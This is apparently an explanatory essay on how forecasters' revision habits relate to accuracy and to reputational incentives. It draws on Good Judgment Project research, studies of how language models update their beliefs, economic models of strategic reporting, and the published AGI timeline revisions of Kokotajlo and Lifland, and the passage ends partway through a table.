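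A surprise can cause both large revisions and a bad score on the same question. Atanasov and colleagues therefore split each person's questions at random into two halves and used the person's revision habits on one half to predict their accuracy on the other. They repeated this with 50 different splits.

The habits were very stable. The correlation between the two halves was 0.98 for the number of forecasts, 0.83 for repeats and 0.79 for step size, compared with 0.75 for accuracy.

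All three habits predicted accuracy. An untrained forecaster with average habits would have a Brier score of about 0.36. This is what the model predicts for someone who differs from the average by one standard deviation on one habit:

| Habit | Below average | Above average |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 (score 0.39) | 2.8 (score 0.33) |
| Average step | 10 points (score 0.33) | 31 points (score 0.39) |
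| Share of entries that were repeats | 1% (score 0.35) | 37% (score 0.37) |

People who revised often were more accurate, people who made large revisions were less accurate, and people who often resubmitted the same forecast were slightly less accurate. This last effect was small and not statistically significant among superforecasters, so it gives forecasters no reason to stop recording when they have considered new evidence and kept their forecast.

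### Habits compared with a track record

Someone choosing between Ruth and Omar might have both their revision habits and their past scores. Atanasov and colleagues tested how much each adds to the other, by putting accuracy on the first half of the questions into the same model as the habits. The figures below show how much a forecaster's average z-score on the second half changed with each standard deviation of the predictor:

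| Predictor | Size of the effect |
|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.173 |
| Forecasts per question | 0.037 |
| Step size | 0.024 |
| Repeats | 0.020 |

Past accuracy counted for almost five times as much as frequency and seven times as much as step size. (The article's text puts a minus sign on the step-size figure, which would mean that large steps were good, but its table shows the opposite.)

The habits, together with whether a person had received training, explained 28% of the differences in accuracy between people. Adding past accuracy raised this to 57%. But past accuracy alone could explain about 56%, since its correlation with later accuracy was 0.75, so the habits added almost nothing for people with long records. This is the most direct evidence available on whether to trust good revisers over people with accurate records, and it favours the latter.

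The comparison favours past scores because the forecasters had long records. The average forecaster attempted 113 questions, so each half contained more than 50. Few people who forecast AI have that many resolved questions. Step size alone had a correlation of 0.45 with accuracy on the other half. If every question is equally informative, the standard formula relating a test's reliability to its length implies that past scores on about seven questions would predict accuracy as well as step size does. With fewer than seven, a reader may learn more from how someone revises than from their past scores. AI questions are often correlated, so a dozen of them could easily provide less information than seven independent questions.

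### What small steps and frequent revisions each indicate

Atanasov and colleagues scored first and last forecasts separately to see where the advantage came from. People whose revisions were one standard deviation smaller had first forecasts that were better by 0.12 on the z-score scale, but last forecasts that were better by only 0.04. Small revisions were therefore mainly a sign of a good first forecast. How often people revised had no relation to the quality of their first forecasts, but revising one standard deviation more often went with last forecasts that were better by 0.18. Frequent revision is therefore the habit to look for when trying to find people who improve on a poor start.

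The four combinations of the two habits scored as follows:

| Steps | Revisions | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Small | Infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large | Frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small | Frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

Discrimination measures how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from events that won't, so higher is better. The Brier score equals the uncertainty of the questions (0.583 here) plus the calibration error minus the discrimination. The best and worst groups' scores differ by 0.140, and discrimination accounts for 0.119 of that, so a reader who checked only calibration would miss most of the difference.

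People who revised often also differed from people who revised in small steps. Frequent revisers logged in more often, clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on a test of open-mindedness. People who revised in small steps did not read more news, but they scored higher on tests of reasoning. Frequency is therefore partly a measure of effort, which forecasters can choose to increase.

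Superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters each season, revised often and in small steps. The 175 in the study averaged 5.1 forecasts per question, in steps of 11 points. They worked in teams of 12 to 15, which may explain some of the extra revising. Among superforecasters, step size predicted accuracy as strongly as it did among ordinary forecasters, but the link between frequency and accuracy was about a third weaker and could have been due to chance. Going from one revision to four probably helps more than going from four to eight.

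### Why copying the habit doesn't work

Atanasov and colleagues tested whether everyone should take small steps, as accurate people do. They recalculated the forecast records with every step up to 30% smaller or larger. With steps 30% smaller, the record that ran 25%, 45%, 9% becomes 25%, 39%, 14%. With steps 30% larger, it becomes 25%, 51%, 4%. They then scored the last forecast in each record.

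Smaller steps made the scores up to 4% worse, while steps 20–30% larger made them 0.3% better. Even people who already took small steps would have scored 0.7% better with larger ones. But people who took small steps scored about a quarter better on average than people who took large ones (0.22 against 0.29, where lower is better). An employer would therefore gain far more by hiring people who take small steps than by telling existing staff to change the size of theirs.

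The tournament also included an experiment, in which the project randomly assigned about half of the forecasters to an hour of training in checking how often similar events had happened before, combining sources, and revising after new information. The training improved accuracy by 8–10% in each season. Trained forecasters made revisions that were 12% smaller, although nobody had told them to. They also made about 15% more forecasts, but that difference might be due to chance.

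Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller steps account for 29% of the benefit of training. Random assignment shows that the training worked, but it doesn't establish the 29% figure, because nobody assigned step sizes at random. Trained people may have made better first forecasts, which would have improved their scores and left them less to correct.

### How far these results apply to AI

The tournament's questions usually closed within months, and nobody has tested whether people's revising habits on such questions predict their accuracy on ten-year forecasts. The forecasters were also volunteers with little at stake in questions such as who would lead Zimbabwe, whereas people who forecast AI often have a job, a reputation or a political cause that depends on the answer.

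Among the questions that could end in either change or no change, 77% ended in no change. When nothing changes, a forecaster who starts by giving change a 10% chance and drifts down to zero will be accurate and take small steps, while one who starts at 50% will have to move further. Small steps may therefore have partly reflected knowing that most dramatic events don't happen.

Another analysis in the study supports this suspicion. The effect of step size was 0.087 on questions that had a deadline and ended in no change, but only 0.028 on all the others. The smaller effect could easily be chance, though only 165 people had answered enough of those other questions to be counted. The effect of frequency fell only from 0.053 to 0.045. Many of the dramatic things that people had forecast for AI did happen in 2026, so the second set of questions is probably the better guide. It suggests that a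 reader should give an AI forecaster some credit for revising often and little or none for revising in small steps.

Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where large shifts are common, and give the example of drug trials, where the public gets a few highly informative results instead of a steady trickle of information. AI news is a mix of the two. A forecaster who moves 25 points when a new model does something most people thought was years away may be revising by the right amount.

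### Strong evidence and weak evidence

In 1968, the psychologist Ward Edwards described people as conservative, meaning they revise in the right direction but not far enough. The simulation partly supports this, since larger revisions would have improved the last forecasts of 65% of forecasters, and smaller ones would have improved those of only 25%. But the forecasts in the project also moved more than the forecasters' uncertainty fell, which is a sign of overreaction.

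A forecaster can swing too much along the way and still not go far enough at the end. Suppose someone goes from 50% to 80%, back to 40% and then to 85%, and the event happens. By the time the answer is known, total movement is 0.475, nearly twice the initial uncertainty of 0.25. But the last forecast was still 15 points too low, and steps 30% larger would have brought it to about 96%.

The experiments by Augenblick and colleagues offer an explanation. They told 500 people about two decks of cards, a green one with more spades and a purple one with more diamonds. Each person saw one card from a deck picked at random and estimated the chance that it came from the green deck. By changing the mix of suits, the researchers tested 16 strengths of evidence. The curve they fitted to the answers implies these typical responses from someone who starts at 50%:

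| Likelihood ratio of the card | Correct answer | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 52% | 54% |
| 1.8 | 64% | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 76% |
| 9 | 90% | 83% |

People treated the weakest evidence as if it were about twice as strong as it was, and strong evidence as if it were weaker than it was. Earlier experiments of this kind didn't show the overreaction because none used weak enough evidence. Augenblick and colleagues think people can usually tell which way evidence points but are unsure how far it should move them, so they respond as if it were of medium strength.

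The pattern also appeared outside the card game. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans how a basket changed a team's chance of winning. The fans overreacted in the first quarter, when one basket means little, and underreacted in the fourth, when it can decide the game. Prices of options on the US stock market swung too much when the options were months from expiring, but not in their last two weeks.

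Most of this year's news is weak evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2040, so forecasters are probably in more danger of overreacting than underreacting when they predict distant dates. The reverse is probably true for a question that closes next month. Augenblick and colleagues don't expect this pattern when people ignore weak news altogether or can't tell whether it should raise or lower their forecast, and people who follow AI often disagree about which it should do.

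Whether people revise too much or too little can also depend on the question they are asked. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave people the same information for two kinds of question. People underreacted when judging the underlying state of affairs but overreacted when forecasting the next outcome. An AI forecaster with the same pattern would be slow to conclude that progress had sped up, yet would change its forecast of next year's test score too much after every result. A reader with records of both kinds of judgment should check them separately.

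### Psychologists facing failed replications

Researchers who have built on a finding are a closer match for AI experts than participants in studies about card games or basketball, because new evidence against the finding could hurt the researchers' careers. In *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies*, McDiarmid and colleagues (2021) asked psychologists how strongly they believed in certain published effects before and after four large projects repeated the original experiments.

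According to McDiarmid's thesis on this research, *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021), the 1,096 participants read summaries of the original studies, estimated the size of each effect, and gave a probability that it was larger than trivial. They answered again after seeing the replication results.

Whether their confidence should have gone up or down, the psychologists revised in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule required if they trusted the replications. They revised as much after unexpected results as after expected ones, according to UC Merced (2021), the university of one of the researchers. They did not become more critical of a replication when it threatened their existing beliefs, and a personal stake in an effect did not discourage them from revising. Tetlock's hedgehogs, by contrast, revised much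 more readily after good news than after bad news.

The psychologists also revised about as much as they had predicted. This supports asking AI forecasters to say in advance what would change their minds, since people seem able to answer honestly. But a forecaster can revise exactly as predicted and still revise too little. To judge whether the predicted revision is large enough, a reader has to look at the likelihood ratio it implies.

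### Language models as test subjects

Researchers can show a language model the same question with and without a piece of news, which is hard to do with a person who has already read the news. In these tests, models revise too much on some tasks and too little on others, as people do.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that every model tested revised too little, though larger models came closer to Bayes' rule. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), when betting markets gave an outcome a probability close to 100%, models that had read news articles tended to give it a lower one. But in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), a model that forecast the next number in a series overreacted to the latest number under all six conditions.

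Models can also abandon an answer too easily when contradicted. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), advice that contradicted a model's answer changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have, while advice that agreed had close to the right effect. Hedgehogs have the opposite bias, since they revise too little. A reader who treats every change of mind as a good sign would mistake the models' bias for a strength.

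Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared models' revisions with those of a human crowd. Their test, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs, each made up of a Metaculus question and a news story. To find the stories, they took comments on the questions and searched the week before each comment for the article most similar to it. Each model made one forecast as of the question's opening date and another as of the story's date, after seeing its headline. They then compared the change between the two forecasts with the change in the crowd's forecast over the same period.

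The researchers tested six small open models, far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The best of them revised its forecast in the same direction as the crowd, or left it unchanged when the crowd did, only 35% of the time. When the researchers asked only whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, the best result rose to 49%. The larger models generally did worse when shown all the news since the question opened instead of only the latest story.

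Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models revise too little, but the answer format may explain part of this result. In the main version, models chose a whole number from 1 to 10, so they could not express a change from 60% to 63%. If the crowd made that change and a model answered 6 both times, it counted as a failure to move. A second version calculated finer-grained confidence from the probabilities the models gave to their own words, and the results were similarly poor.

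### What a crowd can and cannot show

Yuan and colleagues compare models with a crowd instead of with outcomes because an outcome can make a sensible revision look wrong. If good news raises a forecast from 60% to 65% and the event doesn't happen, the revision may still have been correct. A crowd's forecast is also available while the question is open, which makes the comparison attractive for AI timelines.

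Crowds are often hard to beat, too. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared models with prices on Manifold, a prediction market, on 208 questions. Even against the market price from the date each model's training data ended, the models' Brier scores were 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's.

But agreement with a crowd can't show that a revision was right. A group's average forecast tends to absorb news too slowly, so someone who responds correctly on the first day will appear to overreact. EvolveCast would penalise Omar for reaching 50% while the crowd was still at 35%, even if the crowd got to 50% a month later. The crowd may also have responded to information beyond the one headline a model saw. Over hundreds of questions, the luck in individual outcomes largely averages out, so a proper scoring rule can be used to judge revisions without assuming that the crowd is right.

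Forecasters can also be better than the crowd. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a program that searches for evidence and revises a written summary of it and a probability as it goes. On 400 past forecasts from ForecastBench, a standard test, it significantly outperformed a baseline that relied partly on the crowd's forecasts. Rewarding the program for moving with the crowd would have made it less accurate, and the same applies to the few people who expected the AI results of 2026 when the consensus didn't.

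He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, avoid the problem by using no crowd at all. They test the martingale rule by fitting a line to many questions at once:

revision = a + b × starting probability

For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, b should be zero. If b is positive, high starting forecasts tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, whatever the evidence. With b at 0.1 and a at −0.05, forecasts that start at 80% end at 83% on average, and those that start at 20% end at 17%. He and colleagues call this entrenchment and found it across most of the models and subjects they tested. It was worse in some subjects, including forecasting. Where answers were known, more entrenchment was associated with worse Brier scores.

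That makes it one of the few pieces of evidence that a fault in revising, measured without outcomes, predicts inaccuracy. But the evidence comes from programs, and the revisions were made within a single stretch of reasoning, not over months of news. A reader could try the same check on a few dozen of a person's forecasts, if they include some questions on which the event has already happened. Random error in the starting forecasts lowers b, so a positive result is more informative than a zero.

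## What forecasters do when they know their revisions are judged

The Good Judgment Project's volunteers had little reason to care how their revisions looked, but people who publish AI forecasts do care. If readers start trusting forecasters who revise well, forecasters will try to look as if they do. For instance, a score that counts only improvement gives them a reason to start with a forecast they don't believe. Economists have studied a subtler problem, in which forecasters want to seem skilled and the audience judges their revisions before anyone knows the outcome.

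### Exaggerate first, then refuse to move

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, studied a manager who adjusts an investment as private information arrives. Better managers get more precise information, and the market infers how good a manager is from the size of the adjustments. Managers who want to look like fast learners exaggerate their adjustments at first and later become unwilling to adjust at all.

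The same thing can happen with forecasts. Suppose everyone expects next year's best AI model to score 50 on some test, give or take 10 points. Two forecasters each get a private clue every month. The stronger forecaster's clues are typically off by 5 points and the weaker one's by 20. If both follow Bayes' rule, their revisions will typically be this large:

| Revision | Stronger forecaster | Weaker forecaster |
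|---|---|---|
| First | 8.9 points | 4.5 points |
| Second | 3.0 points | 3.7 points |
| Third | 1.8 points | 3.1 points |

The stronger forecaster moves 80% of the way towards the first clue, and the weaker one only 20%, because their clue is mostly noise. By the second month the stronger forecaster has little left to learn, while the weaker one is still catching up. An audience that knows this will admire a large first revision and distrust large later ones, so both forecasters have a reason to exaggerate their first revision and shrink their later ones.

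Li (2005), in *Mind Changes and the Design of Reporting Protocols*, explains which assumption drives each half of this pattern. Exaggeration helps forecasters' reputations at first because they have no stake in the consensus they start from, so moving away from it doesn't admit a mistake. After that, they start from their own previous forecast, and a large revision suggests that their earlier information was poor. Prendergast and Stole didn't need to assume any particular relationship between reputation and reward, only that the audience is still learning who is competent.

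A forecaster who is trying to impress the audience will therefore make a first forecast far from the consensus and then barely revise it. An honest forecaster with very good information will do the same, as the table shows, so a reader needs outcomes to tell them apart. If the forecaster exaggerated, the outcomes will tend to fall between the old consensus and the first forecast.

### When a change of mind is a good sign

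Li also shows that admitting a mistake can improve a reputation. In her model, an expert reports on a yes-or-no question twice, once after an initial clue and again after a more accurate one. The audience sees both reports and later learns the answer. Only the expert knows whether they are strong or weak.

Suppose a strong expert's first clue is right 80% of the time and the second 90%, while a weak expert's clues are no better than coin tosses. The strong expert's clues conflict 26% of the time and the weak expert's 50% of the time. If everyone reported honestly, seeing an expert change their mind would roughly halve the odds that the expert was strong.

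Weak experts know this, so they sometimes repeat their first report when the clues conflict. In an example from Li, only experts whose last report is right get a reward. Weak experts would then hide 60% of their conflicts this way. They would change their reports only 20% of the time, less often than strong experts do, and a changed report would multiply the odds that an expert was strong by 1.3.

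Strong experts don't copy this trick because, when their clues conflict, they are 69% sure that the second is right. Repeating their first forecast would probably mean being wrong twice. Weak experts have a 50% chance of being right either way, so looking consistent doesn't make them less accurate.

The result depends on the strong expert's information improving faster than the weak expert's, meaning that when the two clues conflict, the strong expert is more confident in the second clue than the weak one would be. If a strong expert's first clue was right 90% of the time and the second 91% of the time, the expert would be only 53% sure of the second when they conflicted. A weak expert with a useless first clue and a second that was right 60% of the time would be 60% sure of the second. In such cases both experts may repeat their first report, which makes the second report worthless.

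For a change of mind to be a better sign of skill than consistency, rewards also have to be top-heavy, so that a star earns far more than someone who is merely good. Consistency remains the better sign if rewards rise in proportion to reputation, or if experts don't know how good they are. Attention is a top-heavy reward, but few AI forecasters have enough resolved questions to know their own ability, so readers shouldn't assume that a change of mind shows skill.

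### One final report or several

An evaluator could remove the expert's temptation to look consistent by asking for only one report, after the expert has seen both clues. The expert then has no earlier report to defend and gives their best current view. But the evaluator never hears the first clue, which may have been useful.

Li finds that one final report is better when both kinds of expert would otherwise repeat their first report, or when strong experts are extremely rare. In one of her examples, only one expert in a thousand is strong, and a weak expert's second clue is right 90% of the time. If a strong expert's first clue is right 95% of the time, weak experts will ignore their good second clue about half the time when it conflicts with their worthless first one. They do this to look like strong experts, and because almost all experts are weak, the evaluator loses a great deal of information.

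Asking for several reports is better when experts would report honestly anyway, which happens when even the strong expert's first clue isn't very good. It can also be better when the evaluator must be nearly certain before acting and strong experts aren't too rare, because two reports that agree justify more confidence than one, even if some of the agreement is faked.

If an evaluator waits until the end to ask for the whole history of forecasts, the expert will invent a first report that matches the second. This is another reason to give more weight to forecasts dated when they were made than to a history compiled later.

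### Grading a single prediction

*Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) reaches a more drastic conclusion about how to choose a forecaster. In the paper, a politician watches a forecaster throughout one election and then decides whether to hire that forecaster for the next. The forecaster gets a new clue in each period, and a good forecaster's clues are more accurate. The politician wants to hire the forecaster only if they are good, but every forecaster wants the job.

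If the politician could see the clues, she would consider how well they agreed with each other as well as whether they matched the result. But she sees only what the forecaster reports, and anyone can report the same thing every time. Deb and colleagues prove that the best rule that involves no randomness is to pick a single date, ask the forecaster on that date who will win, and hire the forecaster if that prediction comes true, ignoring all earlier and later forecasts.

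Suppose a rule decides whether to hire a forecaster based on their sequence of forecasts for a two-candidate election and the result. If some sequence got the forecaster hired whoever won, everyone would submit it, and the rule couldn't separate good forecasters from bad. Nobody would submit a sequence that never got them hired. Each remaining sequence gets the forecaster hired only if one particular candidate wins, so submitting it amounts to a bet on that candidate. However elaborate the rule, a forecaster will choose a sequence that bets on the candidate they think is more likely to win. If the rule rewarded large, prompt, well-explained revisions, forecasters would make them for show while placing the same bet.

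The date matters because good forecasters have the largest lead somewhere in the middle. Suppose a good forecaster's clues are right 80% of the time, a bad one's are right 60% of the time, and each predicts whatever most of their clues suggest:

| Clues seen before predicting | Good forecaster is right | Bad forecaster is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 26 points |
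| 21 | 99.9% | 83% | 17 points |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 98% | 2 points |

Deb and colleagues compare this to an exam with one hard true-or-false question. Everyone guesses if the exam is too short, and everyone works out the answer if it is too long. The teacher wants to know how confident each student is, but students would state whatever confidence helped them pass.

One prediction is weak evidence even at the best date, so an evaluator needs many questions. In the table, a correct prediction after five clues multiplies the odds that the forecaster is good by only about 1.4, while a wrong one divides them by more than 5.

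Adding chance to the rule can improve it slightly. Suppose only three clues will arrive. The evaluator can give forecasters a choice between predicting after the second clue and waiting for the third. Those who predict after the second are certain to be hired if they are right, while those who wait are hired five times out of six if they are right. Forecasters will predict at once if their first two clues agree and wait if they conflict. Good forecasters' clues agree more often, so they more often get the better terms. With the accuracies in the table, this widens the gap in hiring rates from 24.8 to 25.3 points. Deb and colleagues prove that adding chance always helps if the forecaster keeps learning for long enough after the best single date.

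The evaluator doesn't need to be able to commit to the single-prediction rule in advance. If forecasters expect her to judge only the forecast on the chosen date, they have no reason to put information into their other forecasts, so she is right to ignore those. A reader who can't sign a contract with a forecaster can therefore do as well as an employer who can.

Money changes the result much more. The evaluator could hire anyone willing to bet on their first clue, winning $20,000 if they are right and losing $80,000 if they are wrong. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time breaks even, while one who is right 60% of the time expects to lose $20,000. If the job is worth less than $20,000 to the bad forecaster, and nobody minds risk, only good forecasters will accept.

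The proof also requires a question with only two possible answers. With three or more, it can be better to ask for two judgements, such as which answer to rule out now and which to choose later. The single-prediction rule therefore applies to whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2030, but it may not apply to a whole timeline, because "When will AGI arrive?" has many possible answers.

### Why early predictions earn more credit

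Forecasters who choose when to speak also reveal something by their timing. In *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, Smirnov and Starkov (2026) consider an analyst who is either an expert, who may at some point learn the answer to a question, or a quack, who never learns anything. The analyst can make a single prediction, at any time, or stay silent.

Quacks must find predicting early and predicting late equally attractive, because otherwise they would all choose the better option and ruin its credibility. An expert gains more than a quack from any reward for being right, because the expert is certain to receive it. So experts will speak as soon as they know the answer only if a correct early prediction earns more credit than a correct late one. For quacks to still find the two equally attractive, predicting early must also have a drawback, which is that the audience thinks less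 of anyone who makes a prediction until the answer is known.

Suppose the audience thinks there is a 50% chance that an analyst is an expert. In the first of two periods, 30% of experts learn the answer and 36% of quacks guess. In the second, 11.2% of the remaining experts learn it and 16.7% of the remaining quacks guess. If half of all guesses are right, Bayes' rule gives the audience these beliefs:

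| What the analyst does | Chance that the analyst is an expert |
|---|---|
| Predicts early, answer not yet known | 45% |
| Stays silent early, answer not yet known | 52% |
| Predicted early and was right | 63% |
| Predicted late and was right | 59% |
| Never predicted | 54% |
| Predicted and was wrong | 0% |

Quacks take this gamble only if the rewards at the top are large enough, as in markets with superstars. Otherwise, everyone who makes a prediction does so at the same time.

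*When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) describes a similar trade-off. Releasing information early exposes it to more scrutiny, so people with something to hide tend to release it late. Gratton and his coauthors find support for this in the timing of US presidential scandals and of initial public offerings.

Readers can reasonably give somewhat more credit for an early prediction that came true, but they should also count the early predictions that failed and notice who has avoided making any, since silent analysts gain respect in this model without showing that they know anything. But the zero in the table is too harsh for AI, because it follows from the assumption that experts speak only when they know the answer, and nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Smirnov and Starkov extend their results to experts who can be wrong, but only under additional conditions.

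### How real forecasters behave

The evidence that forecasters adjust their revisions to look skilled is mixed. In *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996) built models in which forecasters compromise between being accurate and imitating the revision pattern typical of able forecasters. Such forecasts would be biased towards that pattern. But the professional forecasts Ehrbeck and Waldmann studied were biased in the directions typical of forecasters with large errors, so they rejected their models and thought ordinary psychological mistakes were a better explanation.

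According to Li, the data were forecasts of interest rates on new US Treasury bills. Forecasters revised too much, and those who made large revisions had larger errors. This agrees with the Good Judgment Project's finding that people who revised in large steps were less accurate. Li points out that the result also fits her own model, in the case where most experts are weak but report honestly. Rejecting one strategic model therefore doesn't rule out all of them, though the simpler explanation here is that the forecasters were honest and overreacted.

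Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, found evidence of a different motive, the wish to stand out. They used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 40 people forecast US growth, inflation and other economic figures each quarter. Forecasters who wanted to be right when everyone else was wrong would give too little weight to information that everyone has, while those who wanted to stay close to the consensus would give it too much. Gemmi and Valchev checked whether surprises in public information, such as the previous quarter's consensus, predicted the forecasters' errors. They found that forecasters gave public information too little weight and overreacted to their other information.

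Gemmi and Valchev say that isolating the news in each public signal gave them more consistent results on public information than those of Broer and Kohlhas, who blamed overconfidence. Gemmi and Valchev also found that forecasters neglected the last consensus more than published economic data. The wish to stand out would explain this, because the consensus shows what everyone else thinks.

Their best evidence is a comparison with the US Federal Reserve, whose staff forecast the same figures for internal use and publish the forecasts only five years later. Those forecasts showed no sign of either bias. The staff may differ from private forecasters in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that private forecasters' biases are strategic, but the result is what one would expect if having an audience distorts forecasts.

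Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the forecasters' real disagreement was 20% to 80% smaller than it looked. The consensus was more accurate than it would have been if everyone had been honest, because private errors cancel out when forecasts are averaged. If AI forecasters also exaggerate to stand out, readers should trust the middle of a group more than the member who stands out most, and suspect that the members agree more than they seem to.

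In a laboratory, researchers can see what forecasters know as well as what they say. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2018) used two urns of balls, each ball with a coloured shell around a coloured core. Shells always matched cores in one urn and gave no clue to them in the other. A reporter saw the shell of a ball and sent a message about its colour to an evaluator, who then saw the core and judged how likely it was that the ball came from the urn with matching colours. Reporters wanted that judgement to be as high as possible.

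When most cores were blue, a reporter who saw an orange shell could often look better informed by saying "blue". Reporters did lie more when blue was more common, as the theory predicts, but about a third of reports were truthful even when lying was the better strategy.

The evaluators also mistakenly punished errors heavily, which made lying less profitable. When blue was very common and reporters should always have said "blue", the message carried no information, so a careful evaluator would have stayed at 50% whatever the core turned out to be. Real evaluators went to 56% on average when "blue" was right and 30% when it was wrong. Meloso and colleagues suggest making forecasters' past accuracy more prominent to the people who use their advice. However, their reporters sent only one message per ball, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when a forecaster changes their mind.

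### Shading a revision to save face

*Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating* (Christiano, 2018) describes how the wish to look good can distort a revision. A forecaster says in January that there is a 75% chance of a recession. By February the forecaster believes 50%, but saying so would give up credit if the recession came and would look like an admission of error. So the forecaster says 70%, and goes lower in later months. An observer who knows this habit can predict from the first small step that more will follow. Such repeated movement against an earlier view ought to make a reader suspicious.

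Christiano thought this was usually an unconscious bias. Critics replied that someone who believes 50% and says 70% is lying, and that treating it as slow thinking hides the problem. They also thought forecasters could go further than small steps. If an audience punishes visible mistakes and inconsistency, the safest course is to make no clear forecasts and leave no record of old ones. Both accounts can be right about different people. A reader usually can't tell which applies, but the published number is misleading in either case.

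Christiano doubted that disapproving of people who revise too slowly was a good remedy. Forecasters who expect criticism for small revisions as well as large ones may stop revising. Critics would also accuse honest people of revising too slowly when their forecasts drift downwards only because a deadline is getting closer.

Another reply to Christiano was that forecasters should explain their reasoning and get credit for it. Someone who has published the reasons for 75% can point to the evidence that undermined them, which makes a jump to 50% easier to defend than an unexplained slide to 70%. Other people can also use the explanation even if the final number turns out to be poor. Publishing reasons works well among people who are trying to find the answer together. In a hostile setting, the forecasters who most need to explain themselves also have the strongest motive not to, because each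 published reason gives critics something else to attack.

### Remedies for people paid in attention

Most readers of AI forecasts can't hire, fire or pay the people who make them. Public forecasters' reward is mostly attention, which they get when they publish rather than when the answer is known. A striking forecast for 2035 can make someone famous years before anyone can check it, while a headline saying they changed their mind can embarrass them the next day.

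For questions that resolve soon, a reader can adapt the single-prediction rule. The reader takes a set of yes-or-no questions, picks a date for each well before the answer becomes obvious, and uses a proper scoring rule to grade only the forecast standing on that date. The dates should be chosen before the reader sees the forecasts, and kept secret. A forecaster who doesn't know which day will count has a reason to keep an honest forecast up every day, and isn't penalized for changing it because the reader ignores the change. This method gives up the extra information in the revisions, but it is hard to game.

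Long-range forecasts need published reasons because there are no results to grade. Readers should ask for the evidence and the likelihood ratio behind each revision. They shouldn't give extra credit for the size of a revision or for a graceful apology, since both are easy to fake. Forecasters already have a motive to explain their revisions, because explanations can attract attention too. But good writers may seem like good forecasters, so readers should check whether the reasons imply anything that can be tested soon.

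Anonymous surveys might reveal what forecasters privately think, but only if they haven't already taken a public position. The Survey of Professional Forecasters is anonymous, yet Gemmi and Valchev found that its members submit the same numbers they publish elsewhere. An AI forecaster with a well-known date for AGI would probably do the same. Anonymous surveys may work better on new questions, or with researchers who have never published a timeline.

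Journalists and conference organisers, who give forecasters much of their attention, can print a forecaster's past results next to the new forecast, including the questions on which the forecaster gave no number. Forecasters would then face some of the consequences of being wrong sooner, when they receive the attention. Journalists and organisers can also ask forecasters to bet on questions that resolve within a year or two, but the stakes would have to be large, because losing $1,000 won't deter someone who can earn far more from the fame a bold prediction brings.

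## How AI timeline forecasters revised, 2018 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have published enough of their old forecasts for a reader to try these methods on real people. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI before writing *AI 2027* with Lifland and others. This table gives the median date for AGI that each of them held at various times, from the history that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026:

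| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| August 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
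| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's forecast moved 43 years earlier between 2018 and the end of 2022. Twenty of those years came in a single revision in 2020, for which the history includes no reason. He then stayed at 2027 for two years. In February 2025 he moved to 2028, crediting an argument by Lifland and a colleague about how much AI would still be unable to do once it had mastered the standard tests. He also acknowledged, as few forecasters do, that his stated reason might not be the real one. He said the argument probably convinced him because events such as "the pretraining slowdown", an apparent fall in the gains from training ever larger models, had already shaped his intuitions.

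Lifland started at 2060, partly because he assumed that people who go into AI safety lean towards early dates. In 2022 he wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on tests of competition mathematics and general knowledge. His first five revisions all moved his date earlier, eventually to 2031. Repeated revisions away from an earlier view are a warning sign, and Lifland seems to have adjusted for each surprise without asking why they were all in the same direction. In July 2025 he moved his date later, after correcting errors in his model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

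Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasting records are not independent. Kokotajlo revised his forecast in February 2025 because of an argument from Lifland, and revised it again that August after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland thinks he revised his own forecast in 2024 at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. When both men revised their forecasts later in 2025, readers should have given the two revisions less weight than two independent ones.

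### What different arrival dates would imply

Nobody can score these medians until AGI arrives, but we can work out how they would do if it arrived on a given date. Take the three years from January 2023 to December 2025, let each median stand until its author revised it, and read "2030" as the middle of 2030, as Lifland did for his own graph. The average errors would be:

| AGI arrives | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Lifland, if he had stayed at 2050 |
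|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 1.3 years | 11.1 years | 21.5 years |
| End of 2044 | 17.0 years | 8.6 years | 5.5 years |

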